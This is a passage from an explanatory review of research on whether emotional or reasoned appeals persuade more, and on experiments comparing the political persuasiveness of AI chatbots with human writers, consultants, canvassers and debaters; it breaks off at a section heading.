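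Matching may help only when the message is strong, which would reconcile these findings. If matching makes people pay closer attention, voters who care about feelings would find a weak emotional story less persuasive than other voters would, because they would notice its weakness.

Matching is also harder to apply than it sounds. Researchers distinguish between what an attitude is actually based on, what the person believes it is based on, and whether the person generally prefers feelings or facts. Someone may sincerely say they object to a proposal because of its cost when the real reason is dread. A chatbot that relied on this answer would choose the wrong appeal.

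### How well the theory has held up

The central claim of the elaboration likelihood model is that argument strength matters more when people are thinking harder. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed this claim.

*Many Labs 3* (2016), a large replication, was less encouraging. It repeated tests of ten known effects with 20 university participant pools and an online sample. One test came from a 1983 study by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris, in which argument strength mattered more to people high in need for cognition. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, gives the result for 2,365 people tested in laboratories. They found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but need for cognition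 made no reliable difference to the size of that gap, so the part of the finding that was distinctive to the theory did not hold up.

Petty and Cacioppo responded that limitations in the replication could explain its failure. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested this in 2017 and found the original pattern with a revised procedure, but not with the Many Labs one. Testing the explanation was a much better defense than listing flaws, and the replication researchers praised it. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. The revised procedure produced the effect, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and his coauthors had found. By the best estimate, it accounted for no more than about 2.5 percent of the variation in people's responses. There was also no reliable evidence that the revised procedure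 worked better than the Many Labs one.

The effect is probably real but small. Knowing that a voter enjoys thinking would help a campaign very little in deciding whether to put more effort into its arguments.

Simply Psychology also reports the criticism that the model is too flexible to prove wrong easily. For example, it can explain why happiness makes a message more persuasive (it acted as a cue) or less persuasive (it made people more confident in their objections). The model can still make predictions that could turn out wrong if researchers decide in advance how much people will think and when they will feel the emotion, as in the identification-card experiment. But researchers often judge how much people were thinking by how much argument strength affected them, and a study that uses only this measure can't also test whether thinking makes argument strength matter more.

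Opinions won by an emotional appeal can also last. Rocklage and Luttrell (2021), in *Attitudes Based on Feelings*, followed more than 20,000 people over time in seven studies and found that the more emotional an opinion was, the less it changed, especially if it was positive. Much of this evidence concerned Christmas gifts, brands and online reviews, and people may feel more strongly about things they were always going to keep liking. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Opinions and Attitudes Can Last When They Are Based on Emotion* describes an experiment in which people read messages about an animal. Those who read an emotional story about a swimmer's encounter with it changed their attitudes less over time than those who read a less emotional message. These findings don't refute Petty and Cacioppo's prediction about lasting opinions, because they never claimed that all feelings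 are peripheral.

### Using a language model to test the theories

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested the popular ideas that personalizing a message makes it more persuasive and that getting people to engage with it does too. They used GPT-4, which could write a new message for each participant while following the same instructions. This made the results less dependent on one researcher's choice of words.

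In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the view each person started with, or for one side if the person was neutral. Each participant got one of four treatments:

- a generic message
- a personalized message, which drew on the person's age, religion, income, politics and other background
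- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from counseling, in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change and introduced no new arguments

Two control groups read or chatted about board games.

Argyle and colleagues expected the four treatments to grow more persuasive in that order, from the generic message to the motivational interview. Instead, the first three had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest, with no reliable effect on opinions about immigration. The other treatments shifted opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and people also became more willing to vote for a candidate who shared the position GPT-4 had argued for.

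These results rule out a large benefit from this kind of personalization, but not a small one. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points between treatments. If the generic message shifted opinions by 3 points, personalization could have made it a third more effective by adding another point, and the researchers might have missed it. GPT-4 personalized the messages using only people's backgrounds and political views. It did not know whether a person's opinion rested on feelings or beliefs, so the experiments did not test affect–cognition matching.

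The results for conversation are weak evidence against the elaboration likelihood model. In that model, thinking harder can also reduce persuasion by exposing bad arguments. The model does predict that thinking harder makes persuasion last longer, but the researchers could not test this because they measured opinions only once after the treatment, in the same session. Conversation also may not have made people think much harder. Both conversational treatments also used the person's background, so comparing them with the generic message does not isolate the effect of conversation.

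Conversation did persuade people more than static messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but those conversations were longer than Argyle and colleagues' treatments, which took a few minutes at most.

The motivational interview's poor result may be the most informative, because it was the only treatment in which GPT-4 supplied no arguments of its own. Argyle and colleagues think the quality of a message's content may matter more than personalization or engagement, which fits this result. But they did not compare emotional messages with unemotional ones, so the experiments can't show whether a more emotional GPT-4 would have done better.

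In conversations with GPT-4, people often moved toward the other side's position on a policy without coming to see the people on that side as more reasonable or more worthy of respect. The clearest exceptions were the conversations about schools, in which GPT-4 had often argued for tolerance.

### What the theories predict for AI

These theories predict that emotional appeals will help with some audiences and hurt with others. They do not predict that an AI system will be more persuasive than people by being more emotional. A system that could distinguish between these audiences might gain an advantage, but it could also gain one by choosing better arguments.

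The theories also suggest that reasoned appeals can persuade people who barely think about them. Petty and Cacioppo imagined a cigarette advertisement with the headline "20 reasons why Calboros are best". Teenage nonsmokers, who have little motive to study the list, might briefly warm to the brand just because it seems to have so many points in its favor. A chatbot can produce 20 reasons for almost any policy in seconds. The good ones may persuade attentive readers, but the number of reasons may be enough to persuade people who don't read them closely.

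So even if AI persuades more when it makes more fact-checkable claims (a higher claim density), that would not show that people weighed the claims. Researchers could test this by varying the quality of the claims while keeping their number the same, as Petty and colleagues did with the exam speeches. If people are weighing the claims, replacing strong ones with weak ones should make the AI much less persuasive. If people are mostly reacting to how many claims there are, weak ones should work nearly as well, and the new opinions should fade sooner.

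## In experiments, do emotional appeals persuade more than reasoned ones?

On average, emotional appeals persuade slightly more than reasoned ones, but the difference varies so much that the reasoned appeal should persuade more in about four comparisons in ten.

That proportion is calculated from the spread of results in the 2025 meta-analysis by Ng and colleagues in the *Journal of Communication*, assuming the true effects form a bell curve. The meta-analysis is the most direct test of the question available. The researchers searched about 18,600 articles for studies in which some people received an emotional appeal and others a reasoned one. Their 133 samples contained 29,338 people in 22 countries. When a study had measured more than one of attitudes, intentions and behavior, they averaged the results into a single effect.

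The advantage of emotional appeals depended on how individualistic a country was, meaning how far its people see themselves as separate individuals rather than as members of a group. Ng and colleagues measured this with an index from 0 to 100. They estimate that emotional appeals lead by 0.193 standard deviations in a relatively collectivistic country (a score of about 54), while reasoned appeals lead by 0.033, effectively a tie, in a highly individualistic one (about 99). On a 0–100 opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, these leads are about 5 points and less than 1 point.

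The tie applies at the very top of the index. For a country with the sample's average score of 76, the same model implies that emotional appeals lead by about 0.08, or 2 points.

Ng and colleagues expected reasoned appeals to persuade more than emotional ones in individualistic societies, but they did not. They suggest that emotional appeals do better in collectivistic societies because people there treat emotions as shared and so take on the feelings in a message more readily. This is plausible, but countries that differ in individualism also differ in wealth, media and much else. Many of the studies also came from the United States and other English-speaking countries.

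It is unclear how far any of this applies to politics. Ng and colleagues report no separate result for political messages, and their examples include campaigns to get teenagers to eat more fruit and vegetables and to turn people against smoking. They left out stories, metaphors and attack messages, the last because an attack can change how certain people are of an opinion without changing the opinion. That is reasonable for a study of attitudes, but political campaigns put much of their anger and fear into attacks, such as the "Swift Boat" advertisements against John Kerry.

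### Small averages and wide ranges

Other choices about how to write a message have equally unreliable effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalyzed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 people. Each compared two ways of writing a persuasive message, such as with or without a story. The median of the 30 average effects was a correlation (*r*) of about 0.10, which equals a *d* of 0.20, or 5 points on the same opinion scale.

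Two messages can both be persuasive even if the difference between their effects is small. Suppose the emotional case for a $15 minimum wage raises average support by 10 points and the reasoned case raises it by 8. The difference is only 2 points, but a campaign would be pleased with either result.

Strong threats persuaded slightly more than weak ones on average, but the effect varied widely. In 48 studies with 6,432 people, strong threats had an average advantage of *r* = 0.100, or 5 points on the opinion scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 0.178, so the average advantage is probably real. But the prediction interval ran from −0.396 to 0.551, so the next study could plausibly find anything from a 22-point disadvantage to a 33-point advantage. A campaign that always chose the stronger threat would probably gain a little over many messages, but some of them would do much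 worse than a weaker threat would have.

More studies would narrow the confidence interval but not necessarily the prediction interval, because the effect of a strong threat itself varies with the message, audience and topic.

The table gives O'Keefe and Hoeken's results for the choices most relevant to emotion and reason. A positive number means the option named first was more persuasive.

| Choice | Average *r* | Prediction interval |
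|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak threat | 0.100 | −0.396 to 0.551 |
| Vivid or plain presentation | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| Intense or mild language | 0.018 | −0.195 to 0.230 |
| Story or no story | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Negative or positive political advertising | 0.010 | −0.406 to 0.423 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More or less evidence | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

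In 28 of the 30 comparisons, the prediction interval included zero. One exception was a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the seller says something confusing, such as giving a price in pennies, and immediately adds a reason to buy. The other was giving more evidence, a reasoned approach and the only broad choice about content that helped consistently. However, the studies of this approach compared more evidence with less, not evidence with emotion, and the meta-analyses behind the result date from the 1980s. The result for strong arguments also has limited practical use, since no campaign deliberately picks weak ones.

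When results are inconsistent, researchers often look for the conditions under which a technique works. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 93 average effects, each under a single condition such as one type of audience or medium, and 90 of the prediction intervals still included zero. The theories of Petty, Cacioppo and others might predict effects better, because most meta-analyses record only easily observed conditions, not whether an appeal matched the basis of someone's attitude. But nobody has yet shown that the conditions they propose make the effects predictable.

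### Fear, anger and guilt

Combining all emotions may hide differences between them. Fear is the most studied single emotion. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples and found that fear appeals had an average effect of *d* = 0.29. O'Keefe and Hoeken left this result out because some of the comparison groups had received no message, and it is easier to be more persuasive than no message than to be more persuasive than a milder one. When both groups received a message, the stronger threat's advantage was the *r* of 0.10 in the table, equal to a *d* of 0.20.

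Tannenbaum and colleagues could not identify any circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. The wide prediction interval suggests that some fear appeals do, so researchers probably don't yet know which ones.

Fear appeals also need to offer a solution. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) distinguish between information about whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether the person can take it (self-efficacy). A party that warns of hospital closures, for example, has to convince voters that its plan would keep the hospitals open and that their votes could put it into practice. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's data, making the solution sound more effective had an average effect of 0.198 and making it sound easier to carry out had one of 0.199, compared with 0.116 for making the danger sound more severe. The ranges overlap, but frightening people further does not usually seem to be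 the best way to improve a fear appeal. A good fear appeal is also partly a reasoned one, because it includes a claim that the plan would work.

The evidence that anger persuades is weaker. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) pooled 55 studies that compared people whom researchers had tried to make angry with people in a neutral condition. Anger had no reliable effect on attitudes (*r* = −0.03) or intentions (0.06). It did affect behavior (0.15), but 11 of the 13 behavior studies were about negotiation, in which people may make concessions to calm an angry opponent. This result is therefore weak evidence of how an angry advertisement affects a voter.

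Anger did better under some conditions:

- It made attitudes slightly more favorable when the message had strong arguments (0.09), but not when the arguments were weak (−0.05).
- It helped when the message explained that the recommended action would work (0.07), and hurt when the message did not (−0.08).
- Anger left over from something unrelated hurt (−0.09), while anger about the subject of the message made almost no difference (0.03).

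These effects are all small. They were also larger in published studies (0.06) than in unpublished ones (−0.05), which suggests that weak or negative results were less likely to be published.

Guilt appeals seem to work a little. In 2023, Wei Peng and colleagues pooled 26 studies with 7,512 people and found an average effect of *g* = 0.19. That average combines several outcomes, including whether people felt guilty, so it doesn't measure persuasion alone. In a 2000 meta-analysis, O'Keefe found that more explicit guilt appeals made people feel guiltier but persuaded them less, perhaps because they resented the pressure. This finding comes from fewer than ten studies, too few for O'Keefe and Hoeken to include.

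### Emotion in political advertising

The most striking political evidence for emotion comes from Brader's experiments during the 1998 Massachusetts primary, in which he changed the music and images of an advertisement but kept the script. Adults from 11 communities thought they were taking part in a study of television news. They saw one of the advertisements during a break in a local news program, then answered questions about the candidates.

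Adding frightening music and images to the gloomy script raised the share of viewers who moved from indifference or opposition to supporting the advertisement's sponsor by 26 percentage points. Uplifting music and images did not make the upbeat script more persuasive, but they raised the share of viewers who said they would definitely vote by 29 points and made viewers more likely to stick with the candidate they already preferred.

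Both estimates are very imprecise because each comparison involved fewer than 120 people. Brader's test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 10 to 42 points for the fear result and 0 to 58 points for the voting result. Conditions also favored the advertisements, since only 30 percent of participants could name a preferred candidate beforehand, and participants answered before a rival campaign could reply. Brader warned that such short-term changes may fade.

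The experiments also added emotion to an argument rather than replacing it, since every viewer heard a case for the sponsor. Viewers who saw the frightening version seem to have relied more on their views of the candidates' qualities and handling of the issues, and less on their earlier preference. This fits affective intelligence theory, although people who had just switched candidates may also have rated their new choice more highly to justify the switch.

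Advertisements from presidential campaigns have much smaller effects. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments on advertisements from the 2016 campaign, with about 34,000 people. Watching a campaign advertisement instead of an unrelated one changed ratings of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not clearly different from zero. Attack advertisements and positive ones had similar effects.

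If a whole advertisement usually shifts votes by less than a point, changing only its music and images is unlikely to shift them by 26. Brader's result may still be right for a little-known primary in which most people had no firm preference, but it is a poor guide to a presidential race, in which most voters made up their minds long ago.

Hewitt et al. (2024) examined differences between individual advertisements, which small average effects can hide. The study covered 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns had tested in 2018 and 2020 on more than 500,000 people. It included every experiment in the archive, so campaigns could not hide their failures. Some advertisements persuaded slightly more than others, and these small differences could matter in a close race. But when the researchers coded features such as emotion, tone and the use of evidence, common theories about what persuades voters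 were of limited help in predicting which advertisements would work better, and a theory that held in one context could fail in another.

### Types of argument

*The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) tested 336 short arguments, so its results do not depend on the wording of any single one. Blumenau and Lauderdale wrote arguments of 14 types for and against 12 British policies, including fracking, a sugar tax and nationalizing the railways. Many came from speeches in Parliament. The 3,317 participants saw the arguments in pairs and chose the more persuasive one in each pair.

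Arguments that cited experts were the most persuasive on average, and arguments about costs and benefits also did well. Personal attacks and metaphors were the least persuasive. None of the 14 types was simply an emotional appeal, so these results count less against Westen, who admired vivid political language, than they seem to. Blumenau and Lauderdale tested emotion more directly by counting the emotional words in each argument, and found only weak evidence that these words helped. Longer arguments were clearly more persuasive.

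The differences within each type were much larger than those between types. Comparing Britain with other countries was one of the best ways to argue for nationalizing the railways, but one of the worst ways to argue for closing large shops on Boxing Day. If "country comparison" has no dependable effect across issues, the far broader category of "emotional appeal" probably has none either.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 6,600 new participants to check whether the highly rated arguments changed minds. Some participants saw the highest-rated arguments for a policy alongside the lowest-rated arguments against it, and others saw the reverse. Support for the sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group, and the gap was more than 10 points on five other policies. Some arguments can therefore be much more persuasive than others, even though the type of argument makes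 little difference.

### Exchanging stories on the doorstep

Perhaps the best support for emotional appeals over reasoned ones comes from deep canvassing, a style of doorstep conversation in which the canvasser and the voter exchange personal stories without judging each other. A canvasser might describe a friend who is afraid of deportation, then ask about a time when the voter needed help.

In 2020, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In one experiment on immigration, canvassers had no detectable effect on attitudes when they used only arguments. When they also exchanged stories with voters, the voters became less hostile to immigrants, and the change lasted at least four months. The effect was 2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 (*d* = 0.08).

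The effect's four-month duration is impressive, as many persuasive effects fade within weeks. The experiment also took place on real doorsteps, and it isolated the exchange of stories better than most studies isolate emotion. But a story about someone's fear of deportation also contains information about how immigrants live, and being listened to may have made voters less defensive. Kalla and Broockman's results are therefore good evidence that exchanging stories persuades people, but weaker evidence that the emotion in the stories does. The subject may matter too, since hearing about one person's life seems more likely to reduce prejudice against a group than to settle a disagreement about interest rates.

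### Do experiments underestimate emotion?

A defender of Westen could say that these averages are low because researchers are bad at stirring feelings. Someone paid to read a sad paragraph doesn't feel real grief, and a single advertisement stirs less feeling than a year of rallies. Researchers may also write clumsy emotional appeals. Emotional messages may also spread further outside the laboratory, because people share them.

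The complaint about weak feelings does not fit the anger studies very well. In the 28 that measured anger, people in the anger condition were angrier than those in the neutral condition by 0.99 standard deviations on average, a large difference. In the 12 studies that allowed a comparison, mild anger went with slightly more favorable attitudes and strong anger with less favorable ones. Walter and colleagues suggest that intense anger leaves people less able to think about the message. Still, the anger was self-reported, and no ethical experiment can make people as angry as someone whose town has just lost its only factory.

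The short exposure in these experiments is a fair criticism, but it applies to reasoned appeals as well. It would support Westen only if repetition strengthened emotional appeals more than reasoned ones. Repetition might do so, since opinions with a strong emotional basis tend to change less over time. Testing this properly would mean showing people both kinds of appeal repeatedly for weeks and comparing the results.

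Crude wording can't explain much of the political evidence, because professionals made the advertisements that Coppock et al. and Hewitt et al. studied. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiment, politicians' arguments did no better than the ones the researchers wrote.

A better objection is that written messages leave out the speaker's voice. Damann, Knox and Lucas note that journalists and campaign strategists put great weight on how candidates sound, while most academic studies of speeches use only transcripts. They argue that this distorts the results, because speakers change their delivery to suit the topic, and delivery also affects listeners. Brader's frightening advertisement also worked through sound and pictures rather than words.

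But a powerful voice can persuade without stirring emotion. *Voice Persuades* (2019) found that people who try to persuade with their voices succeed by sounding confident, which signals that they believe what they are saying. Listeners may be treating the voice as evidence about the speaker. And studies of written messages are the right comparison for a text-only chatbot.

The best remaining defense of emotional appeals is that their average effect is a poor guide to what a well-chosen one could do. The upper end of Ng and colleagues' prediction interval is a 22-point advantage for emotion. Someone who could tell in advance when emotion would win, and use reason the rest of the time, would be far more persuasive than someone who always used the same approach.

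Experienced campaigners don't seem able to predict which messages will persuade people. In 2024, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked 1,524 political practitioners to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, and compared the predictions with the results of experiments. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than members of the public. A campaign can instead test its messages on a sample of voters before paying to broadcast them. According to Hewitt et al., this helps campaigns find better advertisements, but most of the benefit goes to those rich enough to show them to millions of people.

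## Do AI systems out-persuade people on political questions?

If professionals can barely tell which messages will work, an AI system may not have to be very good to beat them. Single messages written by AI systems have usually been about as persuasive as those written by people, or slightly more so, but in text conversations the most recent systems have out-persuaded every group of people researchers have tested them against, including champion debaters.

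### Single messages

The earliest experiments used models much weaker than today's. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) compared messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with messages written by members of the public. In late 2022, Americans read a short argument by an AI or a person, or a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. On a 0–100 scale, the AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and the human messages by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals make a lead of much more than 2 points unlikely for either side.

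About 94 percent of the people who read an AI message thought a human had written it, almost the same share as among those who read a human one. But readers thought the writers of the AI messages were better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories. The AI messages were about as persuasive as the human ones, while seeming less emotional.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared AI writing with real propaganda, a harder test than a comparison with ordinary volunteers. It used six articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each of the same topics, such as the claim that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. In December 2021, the researchers asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's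 main claim. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4 percent agreed, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version.

These effects are much larger than those in Bai and colleagues' experiments, probably because few readers had firm views on questions such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall.

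A little human help closed the gap. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make their intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6 percent, no longer reliably below the original. When the researchers gave GPT-3 better-written instructions and counted only the best of its three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent, above the original. That last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because the researchers chose the best articles by their results in the experiment, and some of them probably did well by luck.

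Readers found GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the real ones. The standard was low, though, since only 39 percent found the real articles trustworthy and some of those articles contained typos.

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against eight American political consultants. The consultants wrote messages of under 200 words on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. They argued both sides of each issue, as did GPT-4. Among 4,955 readers, GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement such as "deportations are a good solution" and by 2.4 points when arguing against it. Telling GPT-4 to write like a member of the reader's own party did not reliably make its messages more persuasive.

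But all eight consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4's lead came from the right-wing messages. It won by 3.4 to 6.3 points when arguing that elections are rigged, that deportations are a good idea and that vaccine mandates are a bad one. On the left-wing messages, GPT-4 and the consultants were never more than 1.5 points apart, and none of those gaps was reliable. The consultants may have been bad at arguing for things they didn't believe. They don't seem to have put less effort into the right-wing messages, which were as long as their left-wing ones.

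The left-wing messages are therefore the fairer test of GPT-4 against professional consultants, and the two roughly tied. Even this test didn't show the consultants at their best, because campaigns often develop messages in teams over weeks.

By late 2023, when this experiment took place, readers suspected AI authorship more often but were no better at detecting it. More than 22 percent of participants thought an AI had written what they read, including 25 percent of those who had read only human messages.

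Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, including those by Bai and Goldstein. Seven comparisons used single messages and five used conversations. On average, the AI systems were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, or half a point on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The confidence interval ran from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so this near tie describes older systems.

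In a more recent comparison, AI was slightly more persuasive than ordinary writers. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs explaining their political opinions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version from the writer's rating of the issue, notes or full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 percent of the time. In June 2026, the researchers showed a selection of these paragraphs to 7,996 new readers. The AI-assisted versions shifted readers' opinions 1.41 points more than the writers' own.

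The AI's version was 2.87 points more persuasive than the original when it changed readers' impression of the writer a lot, but no more persuasive when it left that impression much the same. The AI changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak, so some of its advantage probably comes from replacing poor writing.

AI assistance also made paragraphs seem far more informative and their writers more confident, more hopeful and less angry. Because these impressions changed together, the experiment can't show which of them was responsible for the difference. In a separate game with real money, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and gave them about 1.6 pence more out of 20.

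The writers in this experiment were explaining what they thought with help from the models, and neither was trying very hard to persuade. Instructions to win readers over might increase a model's lead, but the same instructions might also make a human writer more persuasive. None of these experiments shows whether the newest models can write a better single message than a professional campaign team working at its own pace.

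### Does conversation help AI more than it helps people?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by about 10 or 11 points, compared with about 7 for short messages from the same models.

This comparison of AI with itself shows that GPT-4o persuades better when it can reply, but a canvasser may also persuade better in a conversation than in a leaflet. Argyle and colleagues, whose conversations were shorter, found no clear gain from conversation. To find out whether the format favors AI, researchers have to compare people and AI systems in the same kind of conversation.

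*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 900 people in 600 short online debates. Each participant had to argue for or against a proposition, such as making students wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Each side gave an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion, with a few minutes for each. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation.

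Without the personal details, GPT-4 did about as well as the human opponents. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent (the chance that this happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 22 percent higher with GPT-4, but the confidence interval ran from 16 percent lower to 77 percent higher. With the details, the odds were 81 percent higher than in ordinary debates between people, with a confidence interval from 26 to 161 percent higher. When there was no tie, GPT-4 with the details was the more persuasive opponent about 64 percent of the time.

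GPT-4 with personal details out-persuaded ordinary people, but the details may not have been the reason. The original article concluded that they gave GPT-4 its edge. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a miscalculation in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07).

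The debate format also makes these results hard to apply to campaigns. People who have to argue for a position tend to become more convinced of it, and in three of the four conditions participants moved toward their own assigned side on average. An opponent could therefore score well just by making that shift smaller. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human rivals wrote more.

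About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI. Recognizing it didn't seem to make them harder to persuade, because people who thought they were facing an AI moved further toward its position than those who didn't. But they may have guessed it was an AI because its arguments were so good.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave human persuaders a financial incentive to do well, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still outperformed them. The task was to steer people's answers in a quiz, which is a poor model of political persuasion. People have more reason to go along with a partner who seems knowledgeable when they don't know a quiz answer than when they hate a tax.

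### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the first, in August 2025, they compared a chatbot directly with a human on one issue, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video of a human advocate raised the share of people who supported this by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. A conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3 points.

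All four models in that experiment beat the video, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the minimum wage, where a fault had removed the human video, the chatbots averaged 13.6 points, more than either estimate of what the video would have achieved.

An earlier, similar experiment by some of the same researchers used an older Claude model and found no reliable difference between chatbots and advertisements. The results may have changed because the models got better, or because the two experiments recruited different people.

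The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models but had no human condition, because Chen and colleagues reasoned that the older models had already out-persuaded people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). This time, each chatbot had to argue against whatever the person already believed, so these figures don't show that chatbots had become less persuasive.

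Some of the chatbots' lead over the video may still come from the chat format, since an ordinary person typing in the same chat window might also have been more persuasive than the video.

### Debaters, canvassers and a persuasion tournament

Hackenburg and colleagues had human persuaders use the same chat interface as the AI. Their four experiments on expert persuaders, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy issues. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

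The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each had an information prompt, an instruction to persuade by supplying many facts and pieces of evidence.

The weakest human group was a sample of 132 ordinary crowd workers, who earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. Some ordinary people might be naturally gifted persuaders, just as "superforecasters" are unusually good at predicting world events. To find them, the researchers ran a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 crowd workers had 9,475 conversations. The 87 most persuasive went on to face the AI.

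Those 87 had a financial incentive to try hard. The top four would win between £250 and £1,000, and everyone earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging about £8, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI.

The 56 debaters competed for the same prizes and a similar bonus. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They had three weeks' notice and practised on real participants beforehand.

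For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

The table shows how far each group shifted opinions compared with the control group, and how far ahead the AI was.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
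|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. The debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than the ordinary crowd workers, so skill clearly matters among humans, but the AI's lead over the debaters was even larger.

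The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, which is surprising given their experience. They may be more persuasive in person than when typing.

Some people might be more persuasive than the AI even if the group average is lower, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was. The best was a debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. The researchers adjusted extreme scores toward the group average because each person's score was based on a small number of conversations and was partly luck. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 people scored significantly higher than the AI, compared with about 16 expected by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

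The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the group.

### Can people learn to beat it?

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters a chance to study the AI, as top chess and Go players have studied the programs that beat them. Of the debaters, 43 came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, marked with how much each had changed the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

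After coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI, with messages that were 19 percent longer and had 54 percent higher claim density. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped. The AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI's results from the debaters' experiment, whereas the table combines three experiments.) The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

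Two features of the contest favored the AI. First, the human persuaders couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to stop people from using AI, but the rules may also have slowed them down, and a real campaign worker can keep prepared answers to common objections. Second, the AI's instructions included a strategy that earlier experiments had shown to work, while the humans had to rely on their own judgment until they were coached. A well-informed campaign would also give its AI instructions based on persuasion research.

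### The donation contest

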